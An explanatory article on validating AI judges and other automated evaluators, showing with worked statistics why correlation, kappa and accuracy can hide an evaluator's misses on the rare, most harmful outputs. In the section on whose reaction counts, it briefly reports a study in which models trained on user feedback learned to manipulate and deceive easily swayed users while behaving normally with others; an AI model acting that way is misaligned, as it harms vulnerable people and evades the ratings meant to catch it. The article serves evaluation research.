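# Measuring whether AI evaluators catch the most harmful outputs

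## Why average agreement can hide the worst outputs

A proxy evaluator is an automated scorer whose output stands in for a human judgement or for a real outcome that is hard to observe. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use proxy evaluators to decide whether an answer is harmful, whether an argument would persuade a reader, or whether a model broke its developer's rules. Many of these evaluators are themselves language models, usually called judges, whether developers prompt them with a scoring guide or train them for the job. Developers check a proxy evaluator against a human reference, which consists of human ratings, expert labels or measured human reactions.

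Developers use judges as a proxy for human readers mainly because people are slow and expensive, and there may be more outputs to score than any team could read. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critical look at the case for judges, acknowledge that automated scoring can also spare content moderators repeated exposure to traumatic material. Judges have spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used a judge, while 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 compared it with people. That comparison matters because judges can be a poor proxy. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Judgments*, found that judges only weakly recovered the order in which human readers ranked 290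 disinformation articles.

### The usual validation

Most developers who check an evaluator score a set of outputs with it, collect human ratings of the same outputs, and report one or two measures of agreement. Two such checks found good agreement by the usual standard. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand for *Bloom*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic for testing how models behave, and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with their best judge. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators each labelled 30 responses. They agreed with the judge on 86.7% of labels (Cohen's kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

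Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label from the evaluator and the person. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial". Kappa suits categories, but for graded scores researchers usually report a correlation, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in a review of 134 medical studies.

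Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To compute it, express every score as a distance from the average in standard deviations, multiply the evaluator's value by the human value for each output, and average the products. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it reflects only whether the evaluator puts outputs in the same order as people do. Each is an average over all the items, and the many ordinary items dominate it. Take 10,000 outputs of which 20 are harmful, and an evaluator that orders the other 9,980 exactly as people do but ranks the 20 harmful ones as the safest in the whole set. Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking is still 0.988. Pearson's r is somewhat more sensitive to extremes, though on a bounded scale not by much. Suppose an evaluator correlates with people at 0.70, and both place the 20 harmful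 outputs four standard deviations above the average. If the evaluator gave those 20 an average score instead, r would drop to about 0.68. (On an unbounded scale, such as money lost, a single huge value can swing r a great deal.)

Another, better-known weakness of correlation is that a judge can be consistently too harsh and still correlate perfectly. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA test of 54 judges, requires good kappa as well as an r of at least 0.80. It describes a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and gets an r of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Requiring good kappa catches this constant offset but does little to catch a handful of severe misses, since kappa also pools every item.

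Chehbouni and colleagues point to decades of human evaluation with vague instructions and shifting definitions, so a high correlation with human ratings may show agreement with ratings that were never sound. The arithmetic below nevertheless treats the human labels as correct.

### Ten thousand outputs, twenty of them harmful

Suppose an evaluator reads those same 10,000 outputs and flags 100 of them as harmful. Every output then falls into one of four cells.

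| | Harmful by the human reference | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 12 true positives | 88 false positives | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 8 false negatives | 9,892 true negatives | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are truly harmful, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of truly harmful outputs that the evaluator flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, here 12 of 100, or 12%. Recall and precision have the same numerator and are easy to confuse, but only recall includes the missed outputs in its denominator.

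Accuracy, the share of all outputs in the two correct cells, is 99.04%. An evaluator that flags nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.8%, with a recall of zero, because it would be right about all 9,980 harmless outputs and wrong about only the 20 harmful ones.

Kappa exposes this particular trick. An evaluator that never flags anything would agree with people 99.8% of the time by chance too, so its kappa is exactly 0. But kappa does not reliably pick out the evaluator that catches more harm. Consider one that flags only four outputs, all of them harmful:

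| Evaluator | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.80% | 0.00 | 0% | undefined |
| Flags 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 99.84% | 0.33 | 20% | 100% |
| Flags 100 | 12 of 20 | 88 | 99.04% | 0.20 | 60% | 12% |

The evaluator that misses 16 of the 20 harmful outputs has higher accuracy and kappa than the one that misses eight, but only because it raises no false alarms on the harmless outputs.

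The same thing happens with real judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges at Meta on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The first was 85% accurate and the second 90%, so a team choosing by accuracy would have picked the second. That might be the right choice if false alarms caused serious problems and the violations were mild. But accuracy weights every error equally, so a team relying on it would accept 16 more missed violations in exchange for 64 fewer false alarms without noticing.

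Validation sets are usually small, which makes the problem worse. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 40 outputs has about a 92% chance of containing no harmful outputs, in which case recall can't be computed. Gupta and colleagues used 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours they were trying to provoke, rather than a random sample. They wrote that they cared more about agreement at the extremes of the scale than across the whole scale, and they found that humans and the judge mostly agreed there. Agreement at the extremes is more useful to measure than the overall correlation, but 40 transcripts can give only a rough estimate of it.

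### Decisions that depend on the average

Average agreement is still a reasonable measure. Developers often use evaluators to compare models, such as to see which of two models breaks the rules more often or whether this month's version is better than last month's. An evaluator can miss many bad outputs and still be useful for these comparisons.

Collot and colleagues give the algebra. If a model's true prevalence of harm is x, the share of its outputs that the evaluator flags is

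y = recall × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless outputs that the evaluator flags. The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by (recall − FPR). Take the evaluator with 60% recall, whose false positive rate is 88 in 9,980, or about 0.9%. It flags 100 outputs from a model that produced 20 harmful ones. From a model that produced 40, it would flag about 112 on average. Both totals are badly wrong as counts of harm, but they are in the right order. With only 10,000 outputs per model, chance alone could produce a gap of 12 flags, so the comparison needs more data. It does not need better recall.

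Comparing two models requires the evaluator's error rates to be about the same for both, and comparisons go wrong when they aren't. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judges' agreement with individual votes was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. Even so, two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, picked the same winner as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes showed a clear winner. Each pair had over a hundred contests on average, so errors on single contests largely cancelled out. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven. It favoured one company's systems much more than the voters did, and adding more contests does not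 cancel out that kind of bias.

Average agreement is the right thing to check when ranking models or following a trend, ideally measured on the rankings or trends themselves. Han and Kim expected system rankings to hold up across judges but found that they often did not. Tail recall would not have helped with this problem, which calls for checking each judge against human rankings.

### Decisions that depend on the tail

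The tail is the small set of outputs that are worst by the human reference. Some decisions depend almost entirely on it. A developer may want to claim that a severe harm does not occur, for instance in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluator may also be used to block harmful outputs or to choose which outputs people review. In all of these uses, a false alarm elsewhere does not offset a missed harmful output. If the evaluator that ranked two models passably well were used to filter a million outputs a day at the same prevalence, it would let through about 800 harmful ones daily. If it chose outputs for human review, it would be worse than it looked, because reviewers would see its false alarms but never its misses.

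A claim that harm is absent is the most vulnerable to evaluator error, because an evaluator that misses every harmful output produces the result the developer hopes for. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge inside the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring guide had no category for most of them, and it filed nearly all under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only for a crash or a failed hard-coded check. A study of how well the judge's notes matched human opinion could have found good agreement without revealing that the gate had caught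 none of the defects, so recall has to be measured at the point where someone acts on the result.

Averages also hide severe cases in the scores of the models under test. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) rate each test conversation on five levels of severity and convert the mean to a score out of 100. A model with the best mark on 98 of 100 conversations and the worst on the other two would score 98, so they report the rate of critical failures separately. They apply the same reasoning to judges, and call rank correlation the wrong metric for governance because a judge can rank models correctly while marking critical cases down to minor ones. Their smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high, and two larger judges did so for about 10%. Because GPT-5 is the reference, these figures measure agreement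 with a stronger model, and the miss rate against human ratings could be higher or lower.

Pooling across kinds of harm can also hide poor agreement on some of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It reports a kappa of 0.74 between a panel of three judges and a human consensus. On individual safety criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A developer concerned about the criterion with the lowest agreement would learn little from the overall kappa.

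Few validation studies check whether a judge catches the most harmful outputs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 medical studies that used LLM judges. None of the 49 tested whether the judge graded severity correctly. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three.

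## Deciding which outputs count as the tail

To measure how much of the tail an evaluator catches, a developer has to decide which outputs belong to it by choosing an outcome to measure, a cut-off, and the people whose reactions count. Different choices can put different outputs in the tail, so an evaluator may catch nearly all of the tail under one definition and miss most of it under another. Human ratings are also noisy, so when severe outputs are rare, most of the outputs that ratings place in the tail may be ordinary ones.

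### Which outcome to measure

For a piece of disinformation, a developer could measure how credible readers find it, how many would share it, how far it changes their beliefs, how severe an expert thinks it is, or what damage it does. The damage is usually what matters, but it may come months later and be hard to trace to one output. Developers therefore measure something easier, but the easier measures often give different results.

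Which posts count as the tail depends on whether harm is measured by belief or by sharing. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), between 40% and 61% of participants believed each disinformation post, but average sharing rates were only about 7% for posts on one topic and 15% on the other. Some of these posts would be in the tail if it were defined as posts that most people believe, but none would be if it were defined as posts that most people would share. The posts people believe also differ from the ones they would share. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, people who are asked about accuracy are often good at telling true headlines from false ones, but what they say they would share depends little on whether a headline is true and much more on whether it suits their party.

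Attitudes are a poor guide to actions too. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In a second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. The strategy that relied on information about the issue raised support the most but raised signing the least, by 16 percentage points compared with 24 for the best strategy. Eight or 15 conditions give only a rough correlation, and the strategies had similar effects on signing, so the experiments could have missed a modest link. But a developer who used attitudes to identify the most dangerous strategy would have picked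 the one that raised signing the least.

Many studies ask readers how persuasive a message is. Readers who give higher ratings do tend to be the ones who change their minds, but that could be because some readers are easily impressed by everything, so the highest-rated messages may not be the ones that change the most minds. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes this objection and cites newer evidence against it, in which vaping-prevention ads that people rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings can therefore substitute for measuring changed minds, but a developer has to check that the messages with higher ratings change more minds, and to identify the tail, has to check this at the top of the scale.

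*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a substitute measure can fail. The team used a judge to select convincing misinformation from 10,794 generated narratives, and it kept 8,201 as credible and shareable. Two annotators audited 150 of those and found 114 true and none verifiably false. The judge also rejected all 400 false consumer-finance notices that the team generated later, many of which would have looked like scams. Selecting for credibility had therefore kept plausible news and excluded the fraud. The team also tested whether AI assistants would act on false notices, for instance by making a payment. Five assistants acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Leaving out the rating step raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. Since measuring one outcome can change another, it is safer to measure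 them in separate groups.

### Where to put the cut-off

A developer can define the tail by an absolute threshold, such as "convinces more than half of readers", or as a fixed percentage of outputs, such as the worst 0.2%. When the model changes, the share of outputs that meet an absolute threshold can change, while a fixed percentage selects the same share however harmful those outputs are.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and a model's outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. About 14 in 10,000 outputs score above 50. If safety training lowers the average to 15, only about two do. If a new version is more persuasive and the average rises to 25, about 62 do. So when the tail is defined by an absolute threshold, moving the average by half a standard deviation changes the tail's size several-fold. If the tail is instead defined as the worst 0.2%,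 it contains 20 of every 10,000 outputs in all three cases, and only the score needed to enter it changes, from about 49 to 44 for the safer model and 54 for the more persuasive one.

A claim about safety therefore needs an absolute threshold, because "the evaluator caught 90% of the worst 0.2%" could describe trivial outputs or terrible ones. But a good model may produce too few outputs above the threshold to estimate recall. Defining the tail as a percentage guarantees enough cases to compare evaluators, but a safer model's cases will be milder and perhaps harder to spot, so recall could fall even if the evaluator is no worse. One compromise is to use the score that marks the worst 0.2% of a reference model's outputs as a fixed threshold for later models.

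### Whose reaction counts

Averages hide harm to small groups. Suppose 95% of readers rate an output's harm to them as 1 out of 10 and 5% rate it as 9. Its mean rating is 1.4, so it would rank as less harmful than a mildly unpleasant output that everyone rates as 3. A majority vote would also pass it, and a panel of seven random readers has a 70% chance of including nobody from the 5%.

The group may be far smaller than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people if there are 800 million users. A random panel of 1,000 readers would have about an even chance of including none of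 them.

The same answer can be safe for most people and dangerous for a few. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had a judge score chatbot advice on health and money, with and without a description of the user. The answers averaged about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a description, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge was told the user was highly vulnerable. The team did not validate the judge against human labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A model can also learn to treat vulnerable users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to behave harmfully towards the few who were easy to manipulate and normally towards everyone else, so ratings from typical users would not have revealed the harmful behavior.

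A representative panel is not enough to fix this. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) simulated moderation teams using removal judgments from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments. One team matched the US population, and three were modelled on actual moderators and other online participants. These teams removed 9% to 11% of the toxicity that lesbian, gay and bisexual users perceived, compared with 14% to 18% of the toxicity that other users perceived. When five moderators decided by majority vote, the gap closed only when about 70% of moderators were lesbian, gay or bisexual.

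An alternative is to put an output in the tail if any relevant group finds it severe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some outputs unsafe that the majority had labelled safe, which supports this approach. The ratings should come from the groups themselves. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside a group more often missed harm in content about Asian people, but more often saw harm that members did not in content about women and Jewish people. This approach needs many raters per group, however, as the next example shows.

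### How rater noise creates a false tail

Suppose a developer has 10,000 items, of which 9,500 would each convince 40% of people and 500 would each convince 60%. Those 500 are the true tail, defined as the items that would convince a majority. The developer shows each item to seven people and counts it as part of the tail if it convinces at least four.

The chance that k of n raters are convinced, when each is convinced with probability p, is

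P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. Adding up the cases k = 4 to 7 gives 0.29 for an item of the weaker kind and 0.71 for one of the stronger kind. So about 2,753 weak items win a majority by luck, along with 355 strong ones. Only 11% of the apparent tail is real.

| Raters per item | Weak items in apparent tail | Strong items in apparent tail | Share that is real | Strong items missed |
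|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,753 | 355 | 11% | 145 |
| 25 | 1,461 | 423 | 22% | 77 |
| 100 | 159 | 486 | 75% | 14 |

Even with 100 raters, a quarter of the items in the apparent tail don't belong there, because weak items outnumber strong ones 19 to one. This example is hard because weak and strong items convince at similar rates, 40% and 60%. If the rates were 20% and 80%, 60% of the apparent tail would be real with only seven raters.

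This could ruin a validation study. If a perfect evaluator flagged exactly the 500 strong items, its measured recall against the seven-rater tail of 3,108 items would be 355 in 3,108, or 11%, and the developer would conclude that it misses almost everything. Noise also undermines the rule that counts any group's verdict. With five groups of seven raters and no real differences between the groups, a weak item would have an 82% chance of getting a majority in at least one group.

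Developers often use fewer than seven raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) say three to five per item is common. They simulated how many ratings it takes to reliably tell a good model from a slightly worse one. On a set of 350 conversations labelled for safety, the best designs mostly used 40 to 100 raters per item. On a set of toxic comments, one rater per item was often enough, so the number needed depends on the task. They were also comparing models, which is easier than identifying individual tail items.

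Rating in two stages takes fewer ratings. The developer shows every item to seven people, then shows the 3,108 that passed to 100 new people and keeps only those that convince a majority of the new group. The final tail has about 345 strong items and 46 weak ones, so 88% of it is strong, and the process takes 381,000 ratings instead of a million. However, the first stage loses 145 strong items. If three convinced raters out of seven are enough to pass that stage, the final tail has 440 strong items and 92 weak ones, and the process takes about 666,000 ratings.

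The second stage must use only the new ratings. The 3,108 items convinced 64% of their first raters on average, but they would convince only 42% of new ones. This is regression to the mean, because some of the items were selected only because their first ratings were high by chance. If the developer pooled the old ratings with the new ones, the score would still be partly inflated.

### Reliability and the ceiling on agreement

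Reliability is the share of the variation in items' scores that comes from real differences between the items, with the rest coming from the raters. If one rating has reliability R₁, the average of k ratings has

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. In the example above, R₁ is only 0.008, because most of the items are identical. Seven raters raise it to 0.05 and 100 raters to 0.44. Real tasks are usually less extreme. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawing ability, uses the formula to decide how many raters to hire for a reliability of 0.75. At a single-rater reliability of 0.39, which earlier ratings of drawings had shown, the answer is five.

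Reliability also gives a way to correct individual scores without new ratings. A shrinkage estimate pulls each item's score towards the overall average m:

estimate = m + Rₖ × (observed score − m)

The pull is stronger when the ratings are noisier. It reduces the average error, but it can leave a rare tail out of the estimates. In the example, m is 41%, so an item that convinced all seven raters gets an estimate of only 44%. No item reaches 50%, so a developer who counted estimates above the threshold would find no tail, although 500 items belong in it. The formula works best when true scores follow a bell curve, but here they form two clumps. If the developer knew about the clumps, Bayes' rule would give an item with seven convinced raters a 47% chance of being a strong one. Adding up these chances over all the items would give about 500, the correct size of the tail, though the developer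 still couldn't say with confidence which items were in it.

Other information can sharpen these estimates. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, treat human ratings as noisy readings of a hidden score, which they predict from a judge's scores and features such as length. This is useful when human labels are scarce, but using it to validate the same judge would be circular. If the judge wrongly scored an output as harmless, the estimated human score would also shift towards harmless, hiding the judge's mistake.

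Noise in the human ratings also limits how high any evaluator can score. Even an evaluator that knew every item's true score could only reach a correlation of √Rₖ with the average of k raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which compares a model with people's ratings of how safe streets look, puts this ceiling at 0.37 for one rating per image, 0.74 for the study's average of 7.4, and 0.87 for twenty. Its model reached 0.26, so most of the gap from a perfect correlation was due to the model rather than to noise in the ratings.

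This ceiling is higher than the agreement between two human raters, because averaging many people's ratings removes much of the noise in each one. The two are often confused. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer" on subjective tasks. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), pairs of experts correlated at only 0.16 on average, but a judge correlated at 0.72 with the average of all 16. By the formulas above, the ceiling there was about 0.87. Matching human agreement is therefore a low bar when the humans disagree a lot. A fairer test compares the evaluator with a single person, each checked against the average of other people. With 80 raters of spoken English, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) found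 that one rater correlated at 0.62 with the consensus, while a perfect scorer could have reached 0.99.

Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(Rₕ × Rₑ)

Here Rₕ is the reliability of the human scores and Rₑ is that of the evaluator's scores. If the observed correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.54 and 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.70. The correction helps rule out noise as an explanation for a low correlation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) found that automated tests of persuasiveness ranked the same 15 models very differently, with an average correlation of 0.25. Correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29, so the tests probably measure different things.

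The correction has serious limits for the tail. It adjusts an average over all items and does not show which ones were mislabelled. When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it changes the result greatly, and the result can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that people disagree at random, which is often false.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on mental health. Overall reliability was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention disorders, and much of the disagreement was consistent. When they rated whether a response was clear about the chatbot's limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the most lenient gave a 4. The strictest said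 in an interview that they gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. An average score of 3 represents neither view, and hiring more psychiatrists would only produce a more precise average of incompatible standards. A developer whose experts disagree in this way should choose a standard before labelling, or report recall separately for the outputs each expert places in the tail.

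### Limits on collecting human reactions

Large panels are expensive. At one minute each, a million ratings would take about 16,700 hours. They would cost about £187,000 at £11.20 an hour, the rate Kempermann and colleagues paid the professionals who wrote their user profiles. The two-stage design with the stricter first stage would cost about £71,000. The work also can't be left to a few people, because Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that people judging news articles became less accurate after about 30 in a row.

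Measuring real behaviour also raises an ethical problem that money does not solve. Hackenburg and colleagues could do it because their petitions were for causes such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament, and they debriefed everyone afterwards. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a study that went further, with chatbots arguing for false beliefs. The researchers measured belief before and after the conversation, and again after a debriefing to check whether it had worked. Showing encouragement of self-harm to people at risk of suicide would be much harder to justify, and a debriefing might come too late. Healthy volunteers are a safer choice, but researchers can learn little from their reactions about the people most likely to be hurt.

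Expert panels can replace readers when the harm depends on facts that experts know, such as whether a recommended dose is dangerous or whether instructions for a weapon would work. They can also read material that nobody should show to the public. They are a much weaker substitute when the harm is the reader's own reaction, because a specialist who sees through a false argument can only guess how many other people would believe it. For those outputs, a developer can measure readers' reactions to milder material and use experts for the rest, but has to assume that the evaluator makes similar errors on the mild and severe material.

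## Choosing measures of tail performance

After deciding which outputs belong to the tail, a developer still needs to measure how well an evaluator finds them. Tail recall can be calculated from the correlation that most validation studies already report, but only under a strong assumption about the evaluator's errors, and even then the results are discouraging.

### How much of the tail a given correlation catches

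Suppose the human severity scores and the evaluator's scores are jointly normal. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the evaluator's score for an output is then

e = r × h + √(1 − r²) × noise

where h is the human score, r is the correlation, and the noise follows a bell curve and has nothing to do with how severe the output is. Let z be the cut-off that the worst share q of outputs exceed, which is 2.33 for the worst 1%. The share of those outputs that the evaluator also puts in its own top q is

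overlap = P(h > z and e > z) / q

This probability has no simple formula, but a computer can work it out to any precision.

| Correlation | Worst 5% caught by flagging 5% | Worst 1% caught by flagging 1% | Worst 0.2% caught by flagging 0.2% | Share to flag to catch 80% of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 6% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 13% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 27% | 19% | 11% |
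| 0.9 | 64% | 54% | 47% | 2.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator that flags 1% of outputs misses 87% of the worst 1%. To catch 80% of the worst 1%, it would have to flag 28% of all outputs. For a service that produces a million outputs a day, that means about 280,000 flags a day, 97% of them on outputs outside the worst 1%. Even at a correlation of 0.7, an evaluator that flagged 20 outputs out of 10,000 would find only about four of the 20 worst.

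Someone who has only a Spearman correlation can use the same rows, because it is close to Pearson's r when the scores are jointly normal. Spearman's correlation is 0.48 when Pearson's r is 0.50, and 0.68 when it is 0.70.

### Equal correlations, unequal tails

Two evaluators can have the same correlation with people and very different tail recall. Haugh (2016), in lecture notes on financial risk titled *An Introduction to Copulas*, lists as a common fallacy the idea that two variables' individual distributions and their correlation determine their joint distribution. Haugh plots 5,000 simulated points from each of two distributions. Both have a correlation of about 0.7, and every variable follows the same bell curve, but one distribution is much more likely to produce points where both values are very large. The distributions differ in their copula, or dependence structure, which describes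 how ranks on one variable relate to ranks on the other.

The upper tail dependence coefficient summarises what a copula does at the extreme. If ranks run from 0 (mildest) to 1 (most severe), it is

λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(evaluator's rank > u, given human rank > u)

λ is the overlap that remains as the tail shrinks from the worst 5% to the worst 1%, then to the worst 0.01%, and so on.

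For jointly normal scores, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. Take an output that people place t standard deviations above the average. The evaluator's score for it will be r × t on average, which falls short of t by (1 − r) × t. Only lucky noise can make up the difference, and the noise always has the same spread, √(1 − r²). Measured in units of that spread, the luck required is

t × √((1 − r) / (1 + r))

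which grows without limit as t does. At a correlation of 0.7, an output right at the cut-off for the worst 1% needs about one standard deviation of luck, which 16% of such outputs would get. An output five standard deviations out needs 2.1, which fewer than 2% would get.

A Student t dependence structure avoids this. To simulate one, draw two correlated normal scores for each output, as before, and then divide both by the same random number. For a few outputs that number is close to zero, so both scores become huge together. Something similar could happen with an evaluator if some outputs contained a feature, such as an explicit threat, that pushed both people and the judge to the end of the scale. Because the division stretches the noise along with everything else, the luck required no longer grows with t. For this structure, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012), a paper on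 extreme rainfall, gives

λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + r)))

where ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how often the stretching happens (smaller values mean more often), and T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.7 and ν = 4, λ is 0.39.

Haugh's second distribution uses a Gumbel copula, which has strong dependence in one corner only. Turned one way round, it describes an evaluator that agrees with people best about the most severe outputs. Turned the other way, it describes one that agrees best about the mildest, such as a judge that reliably recognises harmless small talk but can't tell bad answers from terrible ones. The overlaps for four evaluators, all with a correlation of about 0.7, are:

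| Dependence structure | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.2% | Limit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, strongest for mild outputs | 29% | 15% | 8% | 0 |
| Normal | 39% | 27% | 19% | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 4 | 47% | 43% | 41% | 0.39 |
| Gumbel, strongest for severe outputs | 60% | 59% | 59% | 0.59 |

If each of the four evaluators flagged 20 of 10,000 outputs, the worst would find one or two of the 20 most severe outputs, and the best would find about 12. A validation study that reported only correlations would not show this difference.

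This assumption can be tested, as it has been in finance. In *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives*, Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi (2003) tested whether normal dependence, then standard in models of joint defaults, fitted the daily returns of 30 large American stocks. They decisively rejected it in favour of a Student t structure with about 13 degrees of freedom, so the standard models had understated how often extreme moves coincide. An evaluator's errors could depart from normality in either direction.

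The tail dependence coefficient, λ, is of little use in an audit because it is a limit that no dataset reaches. *Tail dependence coefficients*, from the statistics library OpenTURNS, recommends estimating the overlap at several levels and stopping before the data run out. A λ of zero can also understate the overlap at measurable levels. Normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9 have a λ of zero but still overlap by 47% at the worst 0.2%. A developer therefore has to label tail outputs and measure performance at the level that matters for the decision.

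### Recall at a threshold and within a budget

Recall at a fixed threshold c is the same recall as in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs:

recall(c) = (tail outputs scoring c or more) / (all tail outputs)

Recall at a fixed threshold c suits a filter that blocks everything scoring above c, because it describes what that filter does. Lowering c raises recall, so recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. It also changes when scores drift. Suppose an evaluator's scores and human ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, and the threshold flags 1% of outputs. The evaluator then catches about 44% of the worst 0.2%. If an update lowers every score by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, recall drops to about 21%, even though the evaluator's ranking of the outputs and its correlation with human ratings haven't changed.

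Human reviewers usually have time for a fixed number of outputs, B, whatever their scores. The matching measure is

recall@B = (tail outputs among the B highest scores) / (all tail outputs)

For the same evaluator and 10,000 outputs, recall of the worst 20 is about 44% with a budget of 100, 78% with 500 and 90% with 1,000. A manager can use these figures to see how much more budget extra safety requires. For example, doubling the budget from 500 to 1,000 finds two or three more of the 20. Drift does not affect recall here, because only the order of the scores matters.

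The review budget, B, limits recall@B. If a faulty release produced 400 harmful outputs in one batch, a team that reads 100 could find at most a quarter of them, however good the evaluator. Recall@B from an ordinary batch can therefore greatly overstate the share the team would catch in a batch with many more harmful outputs.

### Top-k overlap and partial area under the curve

Top-k overlap compares the k outputs that people rate worst with the k that the evaluator scores highest:

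overlap@k = (outputs in both sets) / k

Overlap@k is recall@B with the budget set equal to the size of the tail, and it appears in the overlap columns of both tables above. It needs no absolute severity threshold, so it works when people have only ranked the outputs. An evaluator that scored 10,000 outputs at random would have an expected overlap@20 of 0.2%, which serves as a baseline. But the measure gives no credit for near misses. An evaluator that ranks the 20 worst outputs in places 21 to 40 gets zero, though a reviewer who read its top 40 would find all of them. Like any measure that uses a percentage-based tail, it also doesn't measure how bad the outputs are.

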